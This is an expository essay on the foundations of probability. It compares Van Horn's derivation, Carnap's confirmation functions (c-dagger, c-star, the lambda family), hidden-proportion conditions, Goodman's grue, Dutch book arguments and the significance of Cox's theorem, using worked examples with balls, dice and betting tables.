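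The theorem guarantees that some changes in how we describe the alternatives leave the probabilities unchanged. This limits the usual objection to the principle, that its answer depends on the description. For example, we can describe a die with the six statements "the die shows 1", "the die shows 2" and so on, or with "the die shows at most 1", "the die shows at most 2" and so on. If the condition includes the logical relations among the statements, each description has six possible cases, which correspond one to one, so every claim about the die has the same probability in both. Van Horn proves this for any two descriptions whose possible cases match in this way.

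Other changes do alter the answer. In Shafer's Sirius example, the theorem gives both of his values for the probability of life, 1/2 if life is the only symbol and 1/3 if we add a symbol for planets and the condition "if there is life, there are planets". Van Horn replies to Shafer that the information differs between the two cases. Franklin, in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, argues more generally that real disagreements about starting probabilities usually come from differences in background information. Whether this explanation is satisfactory depends on how much of our information we can write down.

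### Can a proposition contain everything we know?

Suppose, in the Sirius example, that life has ten necessary conditions, such as planets and liquid water, each with its own symbol. If there is life, all ten must hold, which gives one case. If there is no life, the ten symbols can have any combination of truth values, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. The probability of life is now 1/1,025, although nobody has discovered anything about Sirius, and we could lower it further by thinking of more necessary conditions.

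A defender of the theorem would say that this condition leaves out most of what we know. We have some idea of how common planets and water are, but the calculation represents each only by a symbol. This is a fair answer, but it means that a partial description can be worse than none. The formula's values are reasonable only if X contains nearly everything relevant.

Fiorillo and colleagues accept a similar consequence. If the only possibilities we distinguish are that the sun will rise tomorrow and that it won't, they assign each a probability of 1/2, and they blame our choice of possibilities rather than the mathematics. They also see an advantage in putting all empirical knowledge into propositions, because two people can then disagree about which propositions are true, but never about the probability of A given X.

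Van Horn leaves open whether some background knowledge consists of "soft" relationships, such as a tendency for two propositions to be true together. The theorem assumes that we have expressed all the information as a proposition. Many versions of Cox's theorem, including the one in Van Horn's 2003 guide, avoid the question by allowing X to be an undefined "state of information".

However, we can express unequal probabilities by adding finer possibilities. For the loaded die that shows a 6 with probability 1/2 and each other face with probability 1/10, we introduce ten new symbols and write into the condition that exactly one of them is true, that five of them lead to a 6, and that the other five each lead to a different one of the remaining faces. Counting the ten cases then gives the right probabilities. Van Horn considers this the general source of unequal probabilities. In his view, the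 cases are equally probable at the finest level, and the outcomes we care about are groups of different sizes, as with Bertrand's boxes.

This method can reproduce any probability function with rational values on a finite domain, so in that sense R2 does not force anyone to think that a real die is fair. But the finer cases in Bertrand's puzzle are actual arrangements of coins, while the ten cases for the loaded die are fictional. We chose five of them for a 6 because we already thought that a 6 had probability 1/2, so the theorem only returns that probability and can't be used to check it.

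No finite condition can produce an irrational probability. For example, the probability that an atom decays within a quarter of its half-life is 1 minus the fourth root of 1/2, or about 0.159. This number is irrational, so no ratio of two counts equals it, although such ratios can come as close to it as we like.

Propositional formulas also lack the quantifiers "every" and "some". In the discussion of *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, one participant argued that this does not matter for ten ravens and ten crows, each either black or white, because there are finitely many possible worlds (2²⁰, or about a million) and "every raven is black" is a conjunction of ten statements. Another participant objected that the starting probabilities must then change for each new finite problem, and that nobody had denied that the method works in such restricted cases. The objection is less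 serious for Van Horn's function, which stays the same while the condition changes. But a law about infinitely many ravens is not equivalent to any finite conjunction, so it cannot be a query.

### Infinite domains

Most applications of probability involve quantities that can take infinitely many values. Van Horn adopts Jaynes's "finite sets policy" of first solving a finite version of the problem and then seeing how the answer changes as the number of propositions grows.

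Van Horn's example concerns a point in a square whose coordinates *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1. We know that *y* is below *x*², and we want the probability that *y* is also below (1 − *x*)². To make the problem finite, we divide the square into a grid of small cells and count those under the curves. With a grid of 100 by 100, 3,343 cells are under the first curve and 793 of these are also under the second, a ratio of about 0.237. As the grid becomes finer, this ratio approaches the ratio of the areas, which is 1/12 divided by 1/3, or 1/4.

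Van Horn avoids constructing a grid for every new problem by treating each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s both as a truth assignment to all the symbols and as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Measure theory, the general theory of lengths, areas and volumes, then provides a uniform distribution over the sequences. If the query and the condition are measurable sets and the condition has positive measure, some series of finite formulas approximates them, and its probabilities converge to the ratio of the measures.

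This covers bounded quantities such as proportions, but Van Horn describes it as incomplete. Quantities with no upper limit need a different distribution and a different encoding. In a model that links an unknown chance to a series of observations, the measure of the condition shrinks toward 0 as the number of observations grows, so the result does not apply to infinitely many observations. The result also does not cover Hájek's condition that a random point is either 1/4 or 3/4, which has measure 0.

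Indifference causes more trouble in infinite domains, where the probability of a claim can depend on which quantity we divide into equal intervals. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 1 meter long. If we divide the possible lengths into 100 equal intervals, "the side is below 1/2" is true in 50 of them and has probability 1/2. If we divide the possible areas into 100 equal intervals instead, the same claim becomes "the area is below 1/4" and has probability 1/4, and using finer intervals doesn't change either value.

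The theorem's protection against changes of description does not apply here, because no interval of lengths need match an interval of areas. The condition in each finite problem includes a definite list of cases, so the two answers do not contradict each other. But "the side is between 0 and 1 meter" includes no list, and both series of lists approximate it. Once we choose which quantity to encode in binary digits, Van Horn's result guarantees that a suitable series exists, but it gives no reason to choose length over area.

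R4 fails in the limit. For example, the claim that infinitely many symbols are all true is logically possible, but it has measure 0, the same as a contradiction. Fiorillo and colleagues identify this conflict as the reason equal probabilities and infinite sets do not fit the standard axioms. They require the set of possibilities to be infinite, its members to have equal evidence, and anything possible to have more evidence than something impossible. No real number can then be the probability of each member, because adding a positive real number to itself infinitely often never gives a total of 1.

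Fiorillo and colleagues therefore replace real numbers with hyperrational numbers, which include infinitesimals, so that infinitely many infinitesimal probabilities can add up to 1. This preserves the distinction between possible and impossible statements that R4 requires. Using hyperrational numbers does not settle whether to divide the square's lengths or its areas equally, which they leave to the model that specifies the basic possibilities.

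Swanson's logic handles infinite domains more directly. Its language allows conjunctions of infinitely many statements if we can number them, and a rule of continuity governs their probabilities. But it assumes the addition and multiplication rules, whereas R1 to R4 imply both rules for finite formulas and don't cover infinite ones.

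## Learning from experience and the choice of a starting distribution

In the earlier example with two balls, finding that one was red made the other less likely to be red under one set of weights and more likely under another. So the product and sum rules let us learn from experience, but what we learn also depends on the weights we start with. Now suppose there are three balls, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we find that *a* and *b* are red. How plausible is it that *c* is red too?

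Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, calls the principles for assigning probabilities "fully half of probability theory" as needed in current applications. Cox's axioms do not supply that half, so a follower of Cox has to find starting values elsewhere. Carnap looked for a preferred measure among those that obey the laws, whereas Van Horn's theorem fixes every value once we state the condition. Carnap's preferred measure and the theorem give different answers for the third ball.

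### Equal weights for state descriptions

With three balls and one property, there are eight state descriptions, and the simplest choice is to give each a weight of 1/8. Ball *c* is red in four of the eight, so its plausibility of being red is 1/2 before we look at any of the balls. Two state descriptions remain after we find that *a* and *b* are red. Ball *c* is red in one of them, so the plausibility is still 1/2.

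If all state descriptions start with equal probability, observing some individuals does not change the probability that another has a given property. Carnap considered 101 individuals, of which we have observed 100. Whatever we found, exactly two state descriptions remain, and they differ only in whether the last individual has the property. The probability that it does is therefore 1/2, whether 100, 50 or none of the observed individuals had it. Carnap thought that Wittgenstein had meant this equal weighting in the *Tractatus*. In his 1950 book, Carnap called the resulting function c† (c-dagger) and rejected it because adopting it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

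### Equal weights for the number of red balls

Carnap's own proposal, c\*, groups the state descriptions by how many balls are red (0, 1, 2 or 3). Each group gets a weight of 1/4, which its members share equally.

| Number of red balls | State descriptions | Weight of each under c-dagger | Weight of each under c-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
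| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The state descriptions in which *a* and *b* are both red now have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The one in which *c* is also red has a weight of 1/4, so the plausibility that *c* is red is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. It was 1/2 before we looked at any balls.

C-star leads us to learn from experience because it gives more weight to worlds in which things are alike. A world where all three balls have the same color gets three times the weight of a mixed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap offered this as a replacement for the metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

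Carnap gave different reasons for the two steps of the construction. He found it compelling that a confirmation function should be symmetrical, meaning that swapping individuals doesn't change a state description's weight. "Only *a* is red" must weigh as much as "only *b* is red". But c-dagger is symmetrical too, so this requirement doesn't favor c-star over it. Carnap refused to justify the equal weights of the groups by appealing to indifference, because the groups obviously differ in their logical features. He thought c-star could be justified only by its consequences, so a large part of the case for it is that it lets us learn from experience.

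### The lambda family

In 1952 Carnap replaced c-star with a whole family of functions. Kaneko gives the formula. Suppose we have observed *s* individuals, of which *s*ₘ had the property M. The plausibility that the next individual has M is then

(*s*ₘ + λ · *w*/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

Here *k* is the number of kinds of individual that the language distinguishes, *w* is the number of those kinds that have M, and λ (lambda) is a positive number we have to choose. If the kinds are "red" and "not red", then *k* = 2 and *w* = 1. With λ = 2, two red balls out of two give

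(2 + 2 · 1/2) / (2 + 2) = 3/4

which is the value under c-star. As Fine notes in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, the formula agrees with c-star whenever λ equals the number of kinds.

Before we observe anything, the formula gives *w*/*k*. Afterwards, λ works like a number of imaginary earlier observations, of which a share *w*/*k* had the property. The larger λ is, the more real observations it takes to outweigh them.

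| λ | After 2 red balls out of 2 | After 100 red balls out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.545 |

As λ grows without limit, the values approach 1/2, the constant value given by c-dagger. If λ were 0, the plausibility would equal the observed share, so after two red balls the next would be certain to be red. Carnap considered a similar result, certainty after three favorable cases out of three, hardly acceptable.

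For two kinds and λ = 2, Carnap's formula is Laplace's rule of succession, (*s*ₘ + 1)/(*s* + 2). Laplace applied the rule to any property, and Carnap objected that this leads to contradictions. If a ball must be red, blue or green, the rule gives each color 1/2 before we have seen any balls, which adds up to 3/2. Carnap's formula gives each color 1/3, because each is one kind out of three.

The formula follows from a set of axioms that includes the British logician W. E. Johnson's postulate that the plausibility of a kind depends only on how many observed individuals belong to that kind and how many we have observed in all. But these axioms don't determine λ. One of Carnap's suggestions was to make λ small if we expect one kind to predominate and large if we expect the kinds to be about equally common. Fine found this too vague for a theory that was supposed to establish degrees of confirmation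 by logic alone.

### Van Horn's theorem selects c-dagger

Van Horn's theorem gives equal weight to every truth assignment that satisfies the condition. If the condition is just "*a* and *b* are red", the resulting function is c-dagger. Van Horn calls it ironic that the requirements lead to the one function Carnap explicitly rejected.

C-star conflicts with R3, Van Horn's requirement about irrelevant additions to the condition. The statement "*a* and *b* are red" shares no symbols with "*c* is red", so adding it to a tautology must leave the plausibility of "*c* is red" at 1/2, but c-star raises it to 3/4. Every other member of the lambda family with finite λ also violates R3, because two red balls raise the value above 1/2.

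The other balls are called irrelevant because "*a* is red", "*b* is red" and "*c* is red" are three separate symbols in propositional logic. Although all three sentences contain the word "red", nothing in the logic connects them more closely to one another than to a statement about the weather. Van Horn holds that anyone who thinks the colors of the balls are connected has some information to that effect and should put it in the condition.

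### Putting a hidden proportion in the condition

Van Horn shows how to do this by adding a proposition about the balls' general tendency to be red. In the smallest useful version, there are two balls and the tendency is 0, 1/2 or 1. We write the following into the condition:

- Exactly one of three propositions is true: "the proportion is 0", "the proportion is 1/2" and "the proportion is 1".
- Each ball is in exactly one of two hidden states, state 1 or state 2.
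- If the proportion is 0, neither ball is red. If it is 1, both are. If it is 1/2, a ball is red when it is in state 1 and not red when it is in state 2.

There are three possible proportions and two possible states for each of the two balls, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 truth assignments. The colors follow from the proportion and the states, so they add no further assignments.

| Hidden proportion | Truth assignments | Those with *a* red | Those with both red |
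|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 |

The plausibility that *a* is red is 6/12, or 1/2. Given that *a* is red, the plausibility that *b* is red is 5/6. We have learned from experience, although every truth assignment still counts equally.

We learn directly about the proportion. Finding that *a* is red rules out a proportion of 0 and makes a proportion of 1 twice as probable as 1/2. If we already knew that the proportion was 1/2, we would learn nothing about *b* from the color of *a*. R3 no longer applies, because the condition now mentions both balls and so shares a symbol with "*a* is red".

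A third ball brings the number of truth assignments to 24. Balls *a* and *b* are red in ten of these, and all three balls are red in nine, so *c* has a plausibility of 9/10. This is higher than the 3/4 of c-star because we allowed so few proportions. We can allow more by choosing a larger number K, listing the proportions 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1, and giving each ball K hidden states. Each of the K + 1 proportions is compatible with equally many truth assignments, so each has probability 1/(K + 1). (Van Horn's paper prints 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of an individual proportion, but those values would not add up to 1.) The plausibility that *c* is red, given that *a* and *b* are, is then

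3(K + 1) / (2(2K + 1))

which is 9/10 for K = 2, about 0.786 for K = 10 and about 0.754 for K = 100. As K grows, it approaches 3/4. Carnap's c-star therefore reappears as the result of applying Van Horn's function to one particular condition.

The same method reproduces other ways of learning. Van Horn shows that finite formulas can approximate any continuous starting distribution over the hidden proportion as closely as we like. Fine notes that Carnap's lambda functions also correspond to starting distributions over a proportion. Choosing λ therefore amounts to choosing what to write in the condition. A small λ concentrates the distribution near 0 and 1, and a large λ concentrates it near the middle.

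### Did Carnap ignore prior information?

Van Horn quotes a severe criticism of Carnap by Jaynes, who thought Carnap was looking for a general rule for predicting future results from past ones. Jaynes objected that no such rule exists, because "different inductive rules correspond to different prior information", and that Carnap never even mentioned the concept of prior information.

An example in *Inductive Bias* illustrates what Jaynes had in mind. If we draw three balls from an urn without putting them back, and all three are red, the probability that the next is red depends on what we knew beforehand:

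- If we knew that the urn held five red and five white balls, two of the remaining seven are red, and the probability falls from 1/2 to 2/7.
- If we use Laplace's rule, it rises from 1/2 to 4/5.
- If we knew that a monkey had filled the urn, choosing each ball independently with a 1/4 chance of red, it stays at 1/4.

No formula that takes only the three draws as input can give all these answers. But a confirmation function takes all the evidence as input, and Carnap required us to use all the evidence available, so we can include the statement that exactly five of the ten balls are red. With this statement, c-star makes all arrangements of the five red balls equally probable, and after three red draws the probability that the next ball is red is 2/7. Without it, c-star gives 4/5. Carnap pointed out that when we know the makeup of the whole population, every symmetrical function gives the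 classical values for a sample. A single function can therefore produce opposite rules for learning from different prior information, as Jaynes said a theory should.

The monkey is harder for Carnap to handle, because a 1/4 chance is not a property of any ball and his languages contain no numerical quantities. Van Horn also objects that Carnap limited the evidence to observational reports, which excluded the logical structure of the subject. When individuals must have exactly one of several related properties, like the faces of a die, Carnap changed the definition of a state description instead of adding a statement to the evidence. It is therefore fair to criticize his system for having no place for some prior information, though unfair to say he had no concept of it.

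Even in 1950, Carnap did not claim that c-star was the only adequate function. In 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he compared an inductive method to a tool, such as a saw or a car, that we may exchange for a better one. Later he preferred to choose a method on theoretical grounds rather than by its past success, but he kept enlarging the class of functions he considered acceptable.

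The more serious disagreement is about what we should expect when we have no background information. Suppose the condition states only that 100 balls are red, and the query is whether another ball is red. Carnap gives this a high probability, and Van Horn gives it 1/2. Few people would bet at even odds against the next ball being red, which seems to favor Carnap. Van Horn can reply that hardly anyone lacks background information, since we know a good deal about balls, bags and colors before we start drawing.

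This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theorem difficult to use. Our knowledge of balls and bags is not a list of 101 possible proportions, exactly one of which is correct. Fine observes that experimenters can rarely write out everything they know about an experiment in a simple language. Someone who wants to learn from the balls has to put a definite statement about proportions in the condition, and their best reason for choosing it may be that it leads to sensible predictions. Carnap justified c-star in much the same way.

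### Does choosing the condition replace choosing a measure?

Suppose we know only that a ball has some color. If we describe the possibilities as "red" and "not red", Van Horn's function gives "red" the value 1/2. If we describe them as "red", "blue" and "green", and state that exactly one of these is true, it gives 1/3. As in the Sirius example, Van Horn can reply that the two conditions contain different information.

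The longer condition rules out yellow balls, for example, whereas "not red" allows any other color. But the probability of "red" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever the other two colors are. Someone who had never thought about which other colors there might be would have to choose between the descriptions, and that choice would determine the starting probability.

The values of Carnap's functions also depend on how we describe the balls, but experience reduces the difference between descriptions. With two kinds of ball, c-star gives "red" a starting value of 1/2, and with three it gives 1/3. After two red balls the values are 3/4 and 3/5, and after 100 red balls they are about 0.990 and 0.981. Under Van Horn's function they stay at 1/2 and 1/3 however many red balls we see, unless the condition contains something like a hidden proportion.

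Under c-star, merely adding a word to the language can change a plausibility. If we add "heavy" to a language that contains only "red", there are four kinds of ball, two of them red. After two red balls, the plausibility that the next is red is now (2 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 2/3 instead of 3/4, although we have learned nothing about weight. Fine considers this sort of dependence on language a defect that further axioms cannot remove. We can avoid the change in this case by keeping λ at 2, since half the kinds are still red and the formula gives 3/4 as before. But the plausibility still depends on how finely we divide the colors. After two red balls, λ = 2 gives 3/4 with two colors and 2/3 with three.

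Carnap accepted that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language. The choice of language therefore matters, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Suppose we examine emerald *a* before that date and find that it is green, and therefore also grue. We will examine emerald *b* only afterwards. If we replace "red" with "green" in the condition with twelve truth assignments, *b* has a plausibility of 5/6 of being green. If we use "grue" instead, the same observation gives *b* a plausibility of 5/6 of being grue, which for *b* means blue.

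Neither Van Horn's theorem nor Carnap's formula determines which of these conditions to use. Carnap wanted the basic words to describe only qualities, not times or places. Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, discusses Bradley's more recent proposal to base starting probabilities on how simply we can describe each possible world in a language whose predicates stand for natural properties. Avni objects that this requires a measure of how simple a description is, which arguably nobody has found.

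One might still prefer Van Horn's approach because a condition, unlike a measure, is a statement that can be true or false. If the condition allows only the proportions 0, 1/2 and 1, and the real proportion is 1/4, then the condition is false and we can criticize it for that.

However, two conditions can allow the same proportions and still lead to different predictions. In the version with twelve truth assignments, suppose we list the proportion 1/2 twice, as "1/2 in the first way" and "1/2 in the second way". The proportion is still 0, 1/2 or 1, but there are now 16 truth assignments, with *a* red in eight of them and both balls red in six, so the plausibility of *b* given *a* falls from 5/6 to 3/4. This change is justified if there really are two ways for the proportion to be 1/2. If the two ways are fictional, like the ten cases for the loaded die, we have chosen a measure and written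 it as a condition.

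## Whether a derivation justifies the laws better than an adequacy condition

A follower of Carnap and a follower of Cox can disagree about the third ball and still agree on the product and sum rules, which few philosophers dispute. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, uses "probabilism" for the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It discusses arguments for the view more because it is instructive to see how one could argue for such an assumption than because the view is controversial.

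Carnap had reasons for his requirements, and Cox's premises need reasons too, so the advantage of deriving the laws over requiring them is smaller than it seems.

### Carnap's reasons for the laws

Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Carnap's Logical Theory*, raises a problem for simply stipulating that degrees of support obey the laws of probability. One could stipulate the same for degrees of belief, or for an object's physical tendency to behave in a certain way, but that would not convince anyone who doubted it.

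Carnap gave reasons for the laws instead of only stipulating them, though his reasons vary in strength. He justified the maximum value by arguing that "A or not-A" is true, so nothing can be more certain than it on any evidence. To show that support can have a numerical value, he pointed out that scientists count confirming cases. For example, a physician might report that a new drug helped twelve patients out of twenty, failed in five and had an unclear effect in three. Mayo-Wilson finds this unconvincing, and Carnap himself then discussed five difficulties in measuring how much a case confirms. He wrote that theories of probability generally accept the addition and multiplication laws, and that these laws agree with how reasonable people think and what they are willing to bet.

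The appeal to betting is the more promising part. A fair betting quotient for a statement is the price at which someone would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap used this interpretation to justify the axioms on page 165 of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. If the evidence supports a statement to degree 3/5, betting on the statement at odds above 3 to 2 would be unreasonable.

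Carnap also appealed to frequencies. If our evidence is that 30 of 100 balls are red, it supports to degree 0.3 the claim that a given ball is red. Proportions obey the laws of probability, so degrees of support obey them too whenever they equal known proportions. Most evidence doesn't include a proportion, but Carnap held that we then act on an estimate of one. In section 104 he proved that the average degree of confirmation of several statements equals the estimated proportion of them that are true.

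Carnap proved this for functions that already obey the laws, but we can also use it as a premise. Suppose A and B exclude each other. Exactly one of "A", "B" and "neither" is true, so the share of true statements is certain to be 1/3. If the average degree of confirmation must equal this share, the three values add up to 1. Likewise, exactly one of "A or B" and "neither" is true, so their values add up to 1. Subtracting the value of "neither" from both totals shows that the value of "A or B" is the sum of the values of A and B.

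This is a real argument for Carnap's addition requirement, and it doesn't involve money. But it assumes that degrees of support are estimates of this kind, which a defender of belief functions would deny. It also doesn't justify the product rule, because it compares values given a single condition, whereas that rule connects values given two different conditions.

### A sure loss for the product rule

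In a 1951 review of Carnap's book, the mathematician John Kemeny thought Carnap should justify his definition more strongly, by showing that it was "the only one satisfying certain intuitive conditions of adequacy". Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) repeats the complaint that writers on confirmation had "laid down" the axioms "without any justification", although the same axioms are clearly justified for frequencies.

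Kemeny's review prompted Abner Shimony, then a doctoral student at Yale, to look for a justification in the summer of 1952. Shimony worked through the bibliography of Carnap's book and soon came to Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had independently based the laws of probability on betting. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey examines Keynes's theory before developing his own logic of partial belief. Shimony realized that the betting argument also applied to Carnap's degrees of confirmation.

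The argument shows that if someone's prices violate the laws, an opponent can win money from that person whatever happens. According to Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), bookmakers called such a losing set of bets a "dutch book" and had to avoid it for practical reasons.

To see how this works for the product rule, let B be "odd" and A be "below 4" for one roll of a die. Someone prices a ticket that pays 1 on B at 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 on "A and B" at 0.4. They also price a ticket on A conditional on B at 0.6. This ticket pays 1 if both are true and nothing if only B is true, and the seller refunds the price if B is false. By the product rule, the ticket on "A and B" should cost 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it is too expensive. An opponent makes three trades with this person, who considers each of them fair:

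| The person's gain from each trade | Both true | Only B true | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the conditional ticket for 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Buys the ticket on "A and B" for 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Sells 0.6 of a ticket on B for 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In general, if the prices of the tickets on B, on "A and B" and the conditional ticket are *b*, *q* and *r*, trading *r* tickets on B in this way costs the person *q* − *rb* in every case. If *q* − *rb* is negative, the opponent reverses all three trades. The person avoids a sure loss only if *q* = *rb*, which is the product rule.

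One objection is that we rarely meet such opponents. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, replies that worries of this sort concern the "dramatic device" and do not affect the underlying logic, which in the example is that the person puts two values on the same thing. Suppose we buy the conditional ticket and 0.6 of a ticket on B. Together they pay 1.6 if both statements are true and 0.6 otherwise. A ticket on "A and B" plus 0.6 in cash pays exactly the same. But at the person's prices, the first package is worth 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the second is worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Cox's argument from grouping is similar, since it requires two ways of calculating the plausibility of one conjunction to agree.

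### The theorems of 1955

Kemeny, Shimony and Lehman all published results of this kind in 1955. Kemeny proved that obeying the laws is necessary and sufficient for a set of betting quotients to be fair, and Lehman independently found a similar result. The example illustrates necessity. Without sufficiency, someone might obey the laws and still face a sure loss.

Sufficiency follows from averaging the gains over the possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. If the prices obey the laws, a ticket traded at its probability has an average gain of 0, and so does a conditional ticket, by the product rule. Any combination of these trades also has an average gain of 0, so it can't lose money in every case.

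Carnap, Kemeny and Shimony had read de Finetti's papers together and believed that he had proved only necessity. In 1955 the statistician Leonard Savage told Carnap that de Finetti had also proved sufficiency, which they had overlooked. Lehman also says that the first theorem of his paper is essentially de Finetti's.

Shimony also introduced a stricter standard, which, as *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes it, excludes any series of bets on which a person can at best lose nothing and in some possible case suffers a loss. Someone who gives "the die shows 1" probability 0, although a 1 is possible, violates this standard. They would give away a ticket that pays 1 unit if the die shows 1, so they would gain nothing and could lose 1 unit. Kemeny proved that when there are finitely many cases, the additional axiom needed to meet the standard is regularity, Carnap's requirement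 that every state description have a positive weight. Regularity therefore has the same kind of support as the other axioms, and it excludes the same zero values as Van Horn's R4.

Carnap came to rely on these results. In his later work he listed coherence, the avoidance of sure loss, among the requirements for rational degrees of belief. But he expected less from a justification than Shimony did. In a 1957 manuscript, he separated the problem of justifying the axioms from that of choosing among the inductive methods that satisfy them. In both cases he aimed only at "vindication", which means showing that a method suits a given end. He thought it neither possible nor necessary to prove that inductive reasoning must succeed.

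### What the betting argument assumes

The opponent can take money only because the person will buy or sell at the same price. Someone who has heard Shafer's witness assigns belief 0 both to "below 4" and to its denial. If they sold tickets at these prices, an opponent could take both for nothing and collect 1. They could instead treat a belief as the most they would pay for a ticket, and the maximum belief, here 1, as the least they would accept for one. No opponent could then exploit them. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of probability based on separate buying and selling prices.

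Selling a ticket on A for 0.6 has the same result as buying one on not-A for 0.4, since both gain 0.6 if A is false and lose 0.4 if it is true. So if every statement has a single fair price, the price of A determines the price of not-A. Cox states this connection explicitly as his axiom for negation, whereas in the betting argument it is part of the idea of a fair price. Anyone who rejects the axiom has the same reason to reject the assumption that every statement has a single fair price.

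The argument also assumes that a package of tickets is worth the sum of the individual tickets' prices. This is plausible for small stakes but not for large ones. Carnap recognized that people may refuse to bet their life savings on terms they would otherwise find attractive, and suggested measuring stakes by their usefulness to the person instead of in money.

Even without these two problems, anyone making the argument has to explain why the possibility of loss is so important. Hájek pointed out in 2008 that prices that violate the laws also let a generous bookmaker guarantee the person a profit. In the example, reversing all three trades gives them 0.1 whatever happens. Skyrms's reading deals with this better than the threat of losing money, because putting two values on the same package is inconsistent whether or not anyone profits from it.

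### What Cox's derivation does better

Cox's derivation does not mention prices, so it applies to someone who refuses to bet, or who cares only about how well the evidence supports a claim. It assumes only that some plausibilities determine others in an orderly way. It also meets a form of Kemeny's 1951 demand that Carnap's conventions do not, because it shows that every rule satisfying the premises is multiplication on some scale.

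How much weaker are Cox's demands? We can compare the five premises C1 to C5 in the modern version of the theorem with Carnap's conventions:

- Every function that satisfies Carnap's conventions satisfies four of the premises. Its values are real numbers, it respects equivalence, subtraction from 1 is its rule for negation, and multiplication is its rule for conjunction.
- It need not satisfy C4, the density assumption. Carnap's functions for two balls have only finitely many values.
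- The squares of probabilities can satisfy all five premises, but they violate Carnap's addition convention.

The four premises other than density are therefore weaker than Carnap's conventions, and Halpern's twelve-faced die shows that they are too weak to imply the product rule. With density included, neither list implies the other. Cox derives Carnap's laws, up to rescaling, from premises that are weaker in most respects but stronger in requiring density, so it is misleading to say that he gets them from less.

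The betting argument does not require density. It needs only three prices, and it also works against Halpern's example. Once we know that the die shows 10, 11 or 12, an opponent can take δ/19 from someone who uses Halpern's function by trading tickets on "10", on "10 or 11", and on "10" conditional on "10 or 11".

Prices also fix the scale, which Cox's premises leave open. Someone who reports the square of every probability gives "odd" and "even" 1/4 each for a fair die. If they use these numbers as prices, an opponent can buy both tickets for a total of 1/2 and collect 1. For Cox, this person is using probabilities on another scale. The same is true of the prices in the worked example, because an order-preserving function could turn 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.08, 0.2 and 0.4, which satisfy the product rule (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08).

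Cox's premises therefore do not determine which numbers to use in decisions. We need a further reason to weight the outcomes of an action by their probabilities instead of by the squares of those probabilities. The betting argument gives one, but it relies on assumptions about prices. For someone who wants to measure evidence without making decisions, the scale is a matter of convenience, so this limitation does not matter.

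### Are desiderata just adequacy conditions?

Cox's requirements, like Carnap's, are conditions that a measure must meet before we will accept it. Jaynes openly presented them as things we want by calling them "desiderata". Caticha's aim of designing a general tool for reasoning is close to what Carnap called explication. Neither Caticha nor Carnap tries to discover a measure that people already use.

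If so, the difference is in how easy the conditions are to defend. Mayo-Wilson is inclined to excuse Carnap because an explication adds precision, as mathematicians' definition of continuity does to the everyday idea. But the added precision only permits us to adopt numbers and addition. The weakest-link grader's rule is equally precise, so precision is no reason to prefer Carnap's.

A derivation helps here. Carnap can tell the weakest-link grader only that the grades violate the multiplication convention, which the grader already knows. With Cox's argument, we can trace the disagreement to strict increase, which we can test by asking about the long bank statement. The grader may still give the unusual answer, but has to defend it.

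Other premises are harder to connect with a question of this kind. Jaynes argued that plausibilities must be real numbers because a robot's brain must operate by some definite physical process. Norton replies that robots can compute with all sorts of quantities, and a computer can store two numbers for each statement. The density premise is even harder to connect, since it is unclear what error a person makes by having opinions about only a few propositions. Halpern called every set of assumptions from which he could prove the theorem "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

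One response is that technical premises do not need to be requirements of rationality. Physicists assume that quantities vary continuously because it is convenient, and nobody accuses them of prejudging the facts. This response is reasonable if the theorem is only meant to recommend probability as a convenient tool, but not if it is meant to show that people who do without probability are irrational, because they can reject the convenient premise.

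### Colyvan on the theorem's significance

Colyvan makes a similar distinction in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*. The theorem was meant to justify the subjectivist interpretation of probability, which applies the laws to degrees of belief. Some writers use it to support the more controversial claim that the laws of probability are the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Colyvan argues that it does not support this claim.

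The first claim requires us only to describe a reasonable kind of belief that satisfies the premises. That would answer a critic who thinks that probability concerns only frequencies and asks why rules for proportions should apply to belief, because the theorem then derives the laws without mentioning frequencies. The second claim requires every coherent way of representing uncertainty to satisfy the premises. Colyvan's counterexamples come from nonclassical logic, but belief functions and intervals raise the same difficulty for other premises. *Limits of Bayesianism* (2011), a blog post that endorses Colyvan's objection, attributes the second claim to "many proponents of Bayesianism".

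Van Horn restricts the theorem to true-or-false statements, which narrows the second claim in the same way. This is a substantial concession, although most scientific applications of probability involve only such statements.

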